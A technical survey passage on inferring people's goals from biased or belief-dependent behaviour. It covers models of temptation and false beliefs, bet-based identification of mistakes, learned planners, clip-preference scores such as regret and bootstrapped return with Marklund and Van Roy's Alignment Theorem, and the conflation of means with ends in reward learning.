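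Alice sets out for a café but gives in at a doughnut shop on the way. The model infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

Another walker, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. Her route suggests that she loves noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is not evidence either way if she knew that it was closed. Unlike GeReL, the model infers beliefs and goals jointly.

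The researchers also gave the model three walks by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, and a higher one when its prior made erratic behaviour less likely. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

Nobody knows what these invented walkers really wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of people:

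- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier walks straight to the café. These judges gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.
- They showed 71 others a single walk without this background and asked for explanations in their own words. The judges and the model agreed on the top three explanations for each walk. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits the walks only for a narrow range of rewards.
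- They showed 50 people the three walks, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café.

The first two comparisons are good evidence that people consider the kinds of explanation included in the model. The third is weaker evidence than the similar figures of 54 and 59 per cent suggest. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent, so they may have been guessing. The paper gives a margin of 7 points, which is about one standard error. The figures also measure different things, since all 50 people would have named the café if each person had thought it 59 per cent likely and named the likelier place.

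### Identifying mistakes from bets

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices can reveal systematic mistakes, and that an observer who knows the mistakes can recover the person's goal. They propose making a weak assumption about preferences that nearly everyone would accept, using bets to measure the person's beliefs, and comparing those beliefs with the true odds. If the two differ, the observer looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour in other settings.

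To measure how likely a person thinks an event is, an experimenter asks her to name a number $q$ and then draws a number $r$ at random between 0 and 1. If $r$ is below $q$, she wins a dollar with probability $1-r$ if the event happens. Otherwise, she wins a dollar with probability $r$ if it does not happen. If she believes the event has probability $p$, her chances of winning these two bets are $p(1-r)$ and $(1-p)r$. The first is larger exactly when $r < p$, so she does best by naming her real belief, $q = p$.

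In Kőszegi and Rabin's main example, which is invented, a woman bets on whether a fair coin will land tails. The figure she names is 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. She may be committing the gambler's fallacy, believing that a side that has not come up for a while is due. Or she may know the odds but like betting on a change, which they call a "wacky" set of preferences.

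*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives a related example of how badly the assumption of correct beliefs can fail. After a coin lands heads three times, a woman prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If she knows that the coin is fair, each bet gives her an even chance of $120, so she must like $85 more than $90. But if she thinks that tails has a 55 per cent chance, she expects an average of $104.25 from the first bet and $103.50 from the second, so she is choosing the bet she thinks pays more.

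Once the observer knows that she commits the gambler's fallacy, he can use it to infer which fruit she likes more. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and that after six tails she wants the opposite. Under correct beliefs, both arrangements give her an even chance of each fruit, so she would have no reason to prefer one. Under the gambler's fallacy, she expects the side that hasn't been coming up and wants the blueberries on that side, so she must like them more.

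Bets can also show when people mispredict their own choices. Kőszegi and Rabin propose letting a person attach a small payment to one of two future options, exercise or television. She receives the payment only if she later chooses that option. If she always attaches it to exercise and always watches television, she has mispredicted herself. If she watches television only three times in four, the result is ambiguous, because she may have placed the bet to give herself a reason to exercise. They say they have not found a way to resolve this ambiguity.

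They also cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues (2002) in which long-term heroin addicts put a money value on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were not craving at the time offered significantly less for the dose than those who were, though both groups were valuing it for the same future situation. Even people with years of experience seem to underestimate a craving when they don't have it.

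The method, like Savage's, works only if a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that this condition fails for an investor betting on a stock market crash, since she would be poorer after a crash and need the dollar more.

### Who decides what is a mistake?

Critics can object that this method lets the analyst overrule people's choices by calling them mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their assumptions may contain value judgements, but reply that ordinary revealed preference theory has the same problem. For example, somebody might always choose cake over a painful death but be happiest if the death were forced on her with no alternative. No choice could disprove this, because offering her a choice gives her an alternative, so economists rule it out by common sense.

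The reply shows that every method needs assumptions that cannot be tested by observing choices, but some are much easier to accept than others. Few people would dispute the assumption that nobody wants to lose money on coin flips. It is harder to decide what to assume in another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, in which a pregnant woman wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. But her earlier choice is the better guide if she really wanted to avoid anaesthetic and lacked the self-control to do so.

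Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. That behaviour could show what went on in her mind, but not why a wish formed in comfort should count for more than one formed in pain, as the self-control theory assumes.

One answer is to let people identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which axioms, or rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke their own rules. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. This is a good test for inconsistency and might help the man whose odds depend on the question, but it would not help the commuter, whose choices are consistent.

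It also assumes that people know what they want once they have thought about it. The short essay *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* suggests instead that a person may have only partial models of the world, with clear preferences within each, and that somebody has to construct an overall goal from them. A person who sincerely says that he wants money may never have considered having plenty of it with nothing to buy and no friends. If the essay is right, there is no existing overall goal for betting data to reveal, and the observer's task is partly to help build one.

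### Learning biases from data

Kőszegi and Rabin's method requires the observer to think of the right mistake. A student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline has probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where they ask whether an algorithm could learn people's biases from their behaviour.

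They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it turned a map and a reward function into a policy. Since any goal fits any behaviour under some planner, they had to restrict the possibilities. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tried two ways of getting started:

1. They gave the algorithm 7,000 examples with known rewards, from which it learned the planner. It then kept the planner fixed while it inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks.
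2. They gave it no known rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some planned perfectly, and others were naive, sophisticated or short-sighted. Overconfident demonstrators expected their moves to work more reliably than they did, and underconfident ones less reliably. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods used a neural network as the planner, and the last used an exact calculation that assumed an optimal demonstrator.

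| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily optimal | Learned, with known rewards | Learned, starting near optimal | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
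| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural network planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds only for the demonstrators without noise, for whom the exact calculation did best even when its assumptions about them were wrong. It doesn't hold across the full table because the exact calculation failed badly on several noisy demonstrators.

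The benefit also varied with the demonstrator's bias. With known rewards, learning helped most with noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically, where it beat the better fixed assumption by over 20 points. For overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, whose only bias was a false transition model, it never beat the better fixed assumption. One likely reason is that somebody who misjudges the risk of slipping usually still heads for the best square, so their goal is easy to see. But an observer would not know in advance which fixed assumption to use, and the wrong one could be disastrous.

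Without the near-optimal start or any known rewards, the average fell to 2.6 per cent. This version had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was the best at predicting their moves after the researchers rearranged the walls. Its accuracy for the optimal demonstrator was 72 per cent, against 64 per cent with the near-optimal start.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that he could not define exactly what it means to plan "the same way", because a planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers used a single network and relied on networks' tendency to learn simple rules. Shah also called the version with known rewards unrealistic. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets to the same lottery give twice the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one.

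### Later work

The most direct successor, by Schwarzer and colleagues, infers rewards straight from behaviour without learning a planner. On the same grids, it did at least as well for every type of demonstrator as Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning a planner and then working backwards through it had limited the earlier method's performance.

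They also tested simulated robot arms that reached for the wrong place. Their method coped better with an arm that always reached for the mirror image of its target than with one that often moved at random. A constant mistake can seriously mislead an observer, but an observer who knows about it can correct for it completely. The training usually covered 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards, labels that would be hard to collect for human goals.

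A bias can help an observer who knows about it to infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which does reveal it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires less information about the person. The observer states only how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, and the method returns all the reward functions consistent with those limits. The observer does not have to name a bias, but someone still has to judge how badly each person performs.

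It is also hard to infer what people value while they are still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify her best action by copying her most recent one. But they prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much she values the alternatives. If she tries several restaurants and settles on one, her choice shows that it is her favourite but not by how much. If her choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, she keeps visiting the others occasionally, and how often she does shows how much she likes them.

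## Three models of how people compare short stretches of behaviour

An observer could infer only the product of the commuter's belief about the bridge and her dislike of falling from her route choices. Suppose she instead compares two recordings of herself. In one, she falls through the bridge but still gets to the station, and in the other she walks a 90-minute road. She loses 104 points from the fall and the crossing and 90 from the long walk, so she prefers the walk. The chance of a collapse doesn't affect her answer, because the collapse has already happened. An observer could measure how much she minds a fall by varying the length of the road, without knowing what she believes about the bridge.

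Most recordings in reward learning stop much earlier. If a clip ends with her halfway across the bridge, she has to guess what comes next, so her belief matters again. Marklund and Van Roy examine whether choices between such partial trajectories can still reveal a goal, and find that it depends on how people score a clip.

### The three scores

Write a clip as $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$, so that it contains $T$ actions and ends in state $s_T$. The three proposed scores are

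$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t),$$

$$\text{cumulative advantage} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big],$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Each can serve as the score $S$ in the logistic choice formula. They differ in the role they give to the person's beliefs.

Partial return leaves beliefs about the environment out.

In the cumulative advantage model, people compare stretches of behaviour by adding up the advantages of the actions taken. The advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, where $V_*(s)$ is the value of the state if the best possible actions follow, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The person needs a transition model to calculate advantages, and a learner that infers rewards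 from them has to assume that this model is correct.

The bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus $V$, the reward the person expects after the clip ends. Her expectation can be wrong.

### The regret model and its evidence

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed replacing partial return with regret, the negative of cumulative advantage. They objected that partial return ignores where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. Most people would probably prefer a clip in which a car escapes a similar crash with a scrape, but the first clip has a higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet when it ends.

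When every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{regret} = V_*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V_*(s_T)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is a bootstrapped return with optimal values, so in this case the two models differ only by the value of the starting state. They differ more when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so the regret model gives a winning ticket the same low score as a losing one, while bootstrapped return gives the winning ticket a much higher score.

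Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret reveal a reward function with the right optimal policies, while choices based on partial return may not. For example, adding the same constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change which behaviour is best in a task that ends. If a learner raises the reward for each step from −1 to +1, the agent does best by never finishing.

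The researchers also collected preferences from people. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers recruited 143 people and kept 50, after removing those who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. This left 1,812 preferences.

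The regret model predicted people's answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's answers a probability of about 57 per cent on (geometric) average, and partial return gave them 54 per cent. Both are close to the 50 per cent for guessing, partly because no model can beat guessing when the answer is "no preference".

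Stronger evidence comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People's choices within these pairs still depended on how much each clip had improved the van's position, so they were not just adding up the rewards they saw. When the researchers trained a van on the preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving given enough data, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce.

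All of these participants had learned the true rules, so the study does not show which score people use when their beliefs are false.

### A treasure on a grid

The main example in Marklund and Van Roy's paper is a robot whose owner wants it to reach a treasure quickly. Some invented numbers make the differences between the scores easier to see. Suppose the robot is in the second of eight cells in a row and the treasure is in the eighth. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, which ends the task.

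The owner compares a clip in which the robot moves one step left, away from the treasure, with one in which it moves two steps right. The row has a wall at its left edge, but she may think the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, at the treasure. She would then value the leftmost cell at 9 instead of its true value of 3, because she thinks the treasure is one step away.

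| Score | She knows about the wall: left clip | She knows about the wall: right clip | She thinks the row wraps around: left clip | She thinks the row wraps around: right clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Partial return favours the left clip whatever she believes, because that clip is shorter. The other two scores favour the right clip if she knows about the wall and the left clip if she thinks the row wraps around.

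Suppose she does think so, and the left clip leads by four points. With $\alpha = 1$, she picks it 98 per cent of the time. What an algorithm concludes from this depends on the score it assumes she uses:

- An algorithm that assumes partial return can explain her choices only by rewards within the clips. Her real rewards give the left clip a lead of one point, so it has to find three more, for example by adding a bonus for stepping left.
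- An algorithm that assumes cumulative advantage, and knows about the wall, needs a reason why going left would be the best decision. A second treasure in the leftmost cell, worth 9, would explain it. The robot would then go left and find nothing there.
- An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can leave the rewards as they are and conclude that she places a high value on the leftmost cell. It can then ignore that value and plan with the correct transition model. The robot goes right, which is the opposite of what she chose but gets her the treasure.

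To reach this conclusion, the bootstrapped learner also needs other comparisons, such as one between a robot that steps from the second cell to the first and a robot that takes two steps to get there from the third. Both clips end in the leftmost cell, so that cell's value cancels out. She prefers the shorter clip by one point whether or not she thinks the row wraps around, so the learner can infer that each step is worth −1 to her.

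### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general, given two axioms that relate two rankings. One ranking, $\succeq$, is over lotteries over infinite trajectories, which are probability distributions over everything that could happen from now on. The other, $\succeq_\partial$, is over partial trajectories, or clips. A learner can get comparisons only of clips, but it needs the ranking of lotteries to plan well.

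Axiom 1 requires that a reward function $r$ expresses the ranking of lotteries. For any lotteries $\ell$ and $\ell'$,

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big) \ge 0.$$

In words, the person prefers whichever future she would expect to bring more total reward, as discounting becomes negligible.

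Axiom 2 connects clips to futures. It requires some policy $\pi$ and transition model $P$ for which

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot\,|\,h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot\,|\,h').$$

She prefers a clip if she prefers the future she imagines following it. $\pi$ and $P$ describe what she imagines, and they can be false. However, she must believe that the agent's long-run share of time in each state does not depend on where it starts.

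If both axioms hold, the Alignment Theorem says that:

1. There is a pair $(r,V)$ whose bootstrapped returns rank clips as she does.
2. In every such pair, $r$ also expresses her ranking of lotteries.

The second part makes the theorem useful because a learner can fit any pair that reproduces her choices between clips, discard $V$, and keep an $r$ that represents her goal.

To see why her beliefs do so little damage, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so the proof measures each reward relative to this average. Her score for a clip becomes

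$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + \tilde V(s_T),$$

where $\tilde V(s_T)$ is the total she expects after the clip, measured in the same way. Her beliefs affect $\tilde V$, which the learner discards, and $\bar r$, which is the same for every state and action because of the long-run condition. The recovered reward function therefore differs from the original only by a constant.

For example, suppose she values each step the robot spends in a goal cell at 1 and every other step at 0. If she expects the robot to reach the goal and stay there, $\bar r$ is 1, and the learner can recover a reward of 0 for the goal cell and −1 for all others. If she expects it to be there only half the time, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. In both cases, the reward for the goal cell is 1 higher than for any other cell.

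The proof must also rule out pairs with a different kind of $r$, which it does by comparing clips that end in the same state, so the values cancel. To find where an intermediate reward falls between the best and the worst, it compares a long clip that repeats the intermediate step with one that mixes the best and worst steps in a known proportion. This mixture serves the same purpose as the wheel in the commuter's bet, but uses shares of time instead of odds.

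The argument covers all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones in which a robot jumps across the grid. Marklund and Van Roy note that short clips can be enough under stronger assumptions, such as the logistic formula, because we can then infer how strongly a person prefers a clip from how often she picks it.

Two other conditions are harder to meet. The long-run condition excludes permanent damage. If a robot can break for good, the average reward after a clip in which it breaks may be lower than after one in which it doesn't, so subtracting a single constant no longer works. This restriction is serious because irreversible mistakes are often the ones people most want to avoid.

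The reward must also depend on states the person can observe. A recording can show the commuter reaching the station, but not whether the walk was good for her heart. If she walks for her health, the score she gives each minute depends partly on what she believes about medicine, and the learner will treat that belief as part of her goal. Marklund and Van Roy call the observability requirement a strong assumption and think it should be possible to relax it. The theorem separates goals from beliefs about what happens after a clip, but not from beliefs about how good the events in it were.

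### Two people with one goal

The test used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Both thought the robot would get one step closer to the corner 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stay put. But one knew that the grid had walls, while the other thought it wrapped around.

This makes their values very different. Someone who knows about the walls counts eight moves from the bottom left corner to the goal, so she expects the robot to take 8/0.9, or about 8.9, steps on average. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around counts two moves and expects about 2.2 steps. Relative to the long-run average, the corner is therefore worth −8.9 to the first person and −2.2 to the second.

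The researchers generated short random walks and had each simulated person choose between pairs of them, using bootstrapped return and the logistic formula. The learner fitted a reward and a value for each cell. It recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices, within an error that shrank with more data.

To make the problem harder, they removed clips that ended in the same state. The learner then needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a root mean squared error of 0.1, measured after rescaling the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1. This is only moderately accurate, because a reward function of 0 in all 25 cells would have an error of 0.2. Christiano and colleagues' contractors usually took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 15,000 comparisons needed to learn this one-cell goal would take 13 to 21 hours.

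Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, which the logistic formula may explain. If two clips end in equally valuable states, a one-point difference in reward raises the chance of choosing the better one from 50 to 73 per cent. If one clip already leads by five points because it ends in a more valuable state, the same difference in its favour raises its chance of being chosen from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, a change that takes far more data to detect.

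Showing people only pairs that end in the same state avoids this, because the values cancel out. It sped up learning in the simulation, especially when the values were large. It is also practical, since it requires no knowledge of what the person believes.

The simulation shows that a learner with the right model can find the reward from a finite number of noisy choices. The simulated people followed the formula that the learner assumed, so the simulation does not show that real people choose this way.

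### When the learner assumes the wrong score

A learner usually does not know which score a person uses. Marklund and Van Roy therefore worked out what happens for each combination, given unlimited data. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward function fits the person's goal, and "no" means it may not. For choices based on cumulative advantage, they assume the learner knows the true transition model.

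| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is at least as safe as the alternatives in every row. It covers people who choose by partial return because the learner can set $V$ to zero everywhere. (Such people break Axiom 2, but Marklund and Van Roy repair this by adding an imaginary state, with no reward, that follows every clip.)

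A learner that assumes people compare clips by partial return can infer the wrong rewards if a person also counts the value of the state where each clip ends. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5. In one clip, the robot takes the worse action and ends in a state that the person values at 1. In the other, it takes the better action and ends in a state that she values at −1. She prefers the first clip by 1.5 points. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner will conclude that the worse action has the higher reward. This can happen even when she values both states correctly.

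A learner that assumes people compare clips by cumulative advantage can also go wrong when someone considers only the rewards in each clip. Suppose a robot can be in a good state, where staying gives a very slightly lower reward than leaving, or a bad state, where every step gives a reward of −1. When this person compares single steps, she slightly prefers the robot to leave the good state. If the learner treats her choice as a judgement about the best decision, it will send the robot to the bad state.

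When people choose by cumulative advantage and have correct beliefs, all three learners succeed, because advantages rank policies in the same order as the original rewards do. But the two orders match only under the transition model used to calculate the advantages.

No learner can handle cumulative advantage based on false beliefs. In the treasure row, suppose the robot is in the leftmost cell and its owner thinks that moving left from there leads to the treasure. She considers this the best move, so she gives it an advantage of 0. She would give it the same score even after watching the robot bump into the wall, because cumulative advantage rates the decision, not the result. She scores the walk to the right at −6 in total, so a robot trained on her choices will push against the wall forever.

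In practice she might notice the wall and change her mind, but Marklund and Van Roy's model keeps her beliefs fixed. They suggest letting people learn from the clips as a possible extension.

### When clips start in the same state

Researchers often ask people to compare clips that start in the same state. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that several learning methods require this. The following derivation, which is not in Marklund and Van Roy's paper, shows what researchers lose by using a shared starting state.

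Suppose each action has one certain result, so that action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $s'$. Choose any function $\varphi$ that gives each state a number, and change the rewards and values to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \varphi(s') - \varphi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \varphi(s).$$

When we add up the new rewards over a clip, all the $\varphi$ terms cancel except those for the two ends. The change to $V$ removes the one for the last state. If $B(h)$ is the clip's original bootstrapped return, the new one is therefore

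$$B'(h) = B(h) - \varphi(s_0).$$

If both clips start in $s_0$, then $\varphi(s_0)$ also cancels, and the new pair predicts exactly the same choices as the old one. No amount of data from such comparisons can therefore determine which $\varphi$ is right.

One choice is $\varphi = V$, which moves everything the person expects into the reward and leaves $V'$ at zero. For the owner who thinks the treasure row wraps around, the reward for stepping left from the second cell is then −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 instead of −1. The first two steps to the right each have a reward of −2.

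In the original row, the added terms cancel along any route between the same two cells, so the robot still does best by going right. If somebody builds a wall between the first two cells, stepping left from the second cell leaves the robot where it is, but the learned reward for that action is still 0. Pushing against the wall therefore earns 0, while going to the treasure earns a total of −4, so the robot stays and pushes. With the owner's real rewards, each push would earn −1 and going to the treasure would earn 4.

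Shared starting states therefore make it unsafe to reuse a learned goal after the environment changes. Comparing clips with different starts restores the lost information, because $\varphi(s_0)$ no longer cancels. Restricting the reward function can also help. In the 5-by-5 simulation, rewards depended only on the robot's cell, not its move, so the learner could not have included the values in the rewards.

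One of Marklund and Van Roy's proposed extensions could bring the ambiguity back, even when clips start in different places. They say that their model could easily cover people who choose by the deterministic form of regret, by adding a quantity for the starting state. But by the same algebra, that quantity can absorb $\varphi(s_0)$ if the learner can choose it freely.

Goals can therefore be separated from beliefs only if people ignore how good the starting position was. That may be unrealistic, since someone judging drivers might well give more credit for escaping a dangerous position than for driving safely along an empty road. Knox and colleagues tested a score that added the value of the last state to the partial return and ignored the value of the starting state. When they used it to learn rewards from their human data, it did no better than regret, and sometimes worse. This is weak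 evidence against bootstrapped return, because the test covered only the version with correct, optimal values.

### Tests on people since 2024

Later work has used bootstrapped return mainly as an assumption. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses it to study learners that mistake value for reward. Assmus and colleagues use a similar score in an algorithm that trains a policy from comparisons without learning a reward function. Their score adds an estimate, with bounded error, of how well the current policy will do after the clip.

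They argue that this requires people to know less than the regret model does, because someone who doesn't know the best possible policy can usually still guess how the behaviour they are watching will continue. In their formula, the person discounts whatever comes after the clip, so longer clips reduce the effect of a false belief. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate at the end of a 20-step clip gets only 14 per cent of its full weight. They tested the algorithm on simulated robots and a language model, which shows that it can learn but not that people use this score.

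Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran the closest recent experiments with people in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (last revised April 2026). They used the delivery van again and tried to change how people scored clips without changing the goal. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards that score, and so did training them to calculate it.

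Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their choices significantly towards partial return, although each group had only nine people. If wording can change the score people use, there may be no single right model of how they compare clips.

One experiment tried to separate judgements of decisions from judgements of results. The grid had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers compared regret with a score they call change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. Both stretches in a pair always began in the same state, so this value cancelled out. The experiment therefore tested a special case of the bootstrapped model, in which people have correct beliefs and expect the best possible actions to follow.

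The result was inconclusive. Each group had ten people, and neither reworded question moved choices significantly towards the score it was meant to encourage. The question about which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to encourage judgements of results, but it moved choices significantly towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the general bootstrapped model to future work.

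None of these experiments gave people false beliefs, but the trial with Elfie and the slippery ground did. That trial raises a further difficulty for the bootstrapped model, because participants saw planned routes instead of recordings. If they had treated both routes to the cookie as walks that had already ended safely, the final states would have had the same value, and beliefs about slipping should not have affected their feedback. Those beliefs did affect it, so participants seem to have judged the routes by what might happen on the way. A learner that treated such judgements as scores for completed walks would again mistake a fear of slipping for a dislike of short routes.

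## When expected future benefit is learned as a goal

The observer at the footbridge got the commuter's goal wrong because the commuter had a false belief. A learner can also get a person's goal wrong when all of that person's beliefs are true, if it ignores what the person expects to happen later.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) describes Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may want to be healthy and think vegetables will help. She might then hate eating them and be grateful for a healthier ice cream.

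Suppose eating the ice cream is worth 3 points to Alice and eating the vegetables −1, but the vegetables also bring health benefits worth 6 later on. The vegetables are then worth 5 in total, two points more than the ice cream. A learner that scores her options by partial return counts only what happens during the meal, so it infers that she likes eating vegetables two points more than eating ice cream, when she actually likes eating them four points less. The learner could know everything about nutrition and still make this mistake, because its formula has no term for what comes after the meal.

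Alice's goal is health, and vegetables are a means to it. In some tasks, people can write down the goal directly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win. A reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position describes the whole goal. Few tasks outside games have goals that are this easy to write down, so researchers learn rewards from people's choices, which reflect means as well as goals.

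Christiano and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017. On their simulated robot tasks, a reward function learned from 1,400 comparisons trained robots slightly better than the true reward did. They suggested that their procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour usually followed by high reward, which makes it easier for a robot to reach the high reward.

They counted this as a benefit. Nobody's expectations caused it, because the comparisons came from a program that checked which clip had earned more real reward. A likely explanation is that the steps leading up to a reward often fall in the same clip as the reward, and comparing totals doesn't show which step earned it. A learner can therefore mistake means for ends without any influence from human expectations, which are another cause of this mistake.

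### The degree of conflation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call the mistake conflation and define how much of it a learned reward function $\hat r$ contains. They compare $\hat r$ with the true reward $r$ and with $V_*(s)$, the total reward above the long-run average that a person can expect from state $s$ onward under the best policy. The learned reward conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

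in every state, for some positive $c$, some $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ stretch and shift the learned rewards, which doesn't change which policy earns most per step. At $\beta = 1$ the learner has simply taken value for reward.

### Three states

Their main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward $M$. In each state the agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the means, but only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Moving from the means always leads to the end. Staying always works in these two states, but from the end the agent returns to the common state whichever action it chooses.

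Let $M$ be 20 and $\varepsilon$ be 1/36, the chance of a double six. In each round, an agent that always moves spends 36 steps on average in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The round takes 38 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the agent averages 0.5 per step. In general, the average is $\varepsilon(M-1)/(1+2\varepsilon)$. An agent that moves to the means and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

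If the common state has a value of 0, being at the end is worth 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, because the agent collects 20 in a step that would earn 0.5 on average. Being at the means is worth −1 − 0.5 + 19.5 = 18. The means is unpleasant in itself but almost as valuable as the end, because the hard part, getting out of the common state, is over.

The table shows what happens as the learner mixes in more of this value.

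| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward at the end | Learned average for reaching the end | Learned average for staying at the means | Policy the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.50 | −1 | Reach the end |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 19.98 | 0.52 | −0.05 | Reach the end |
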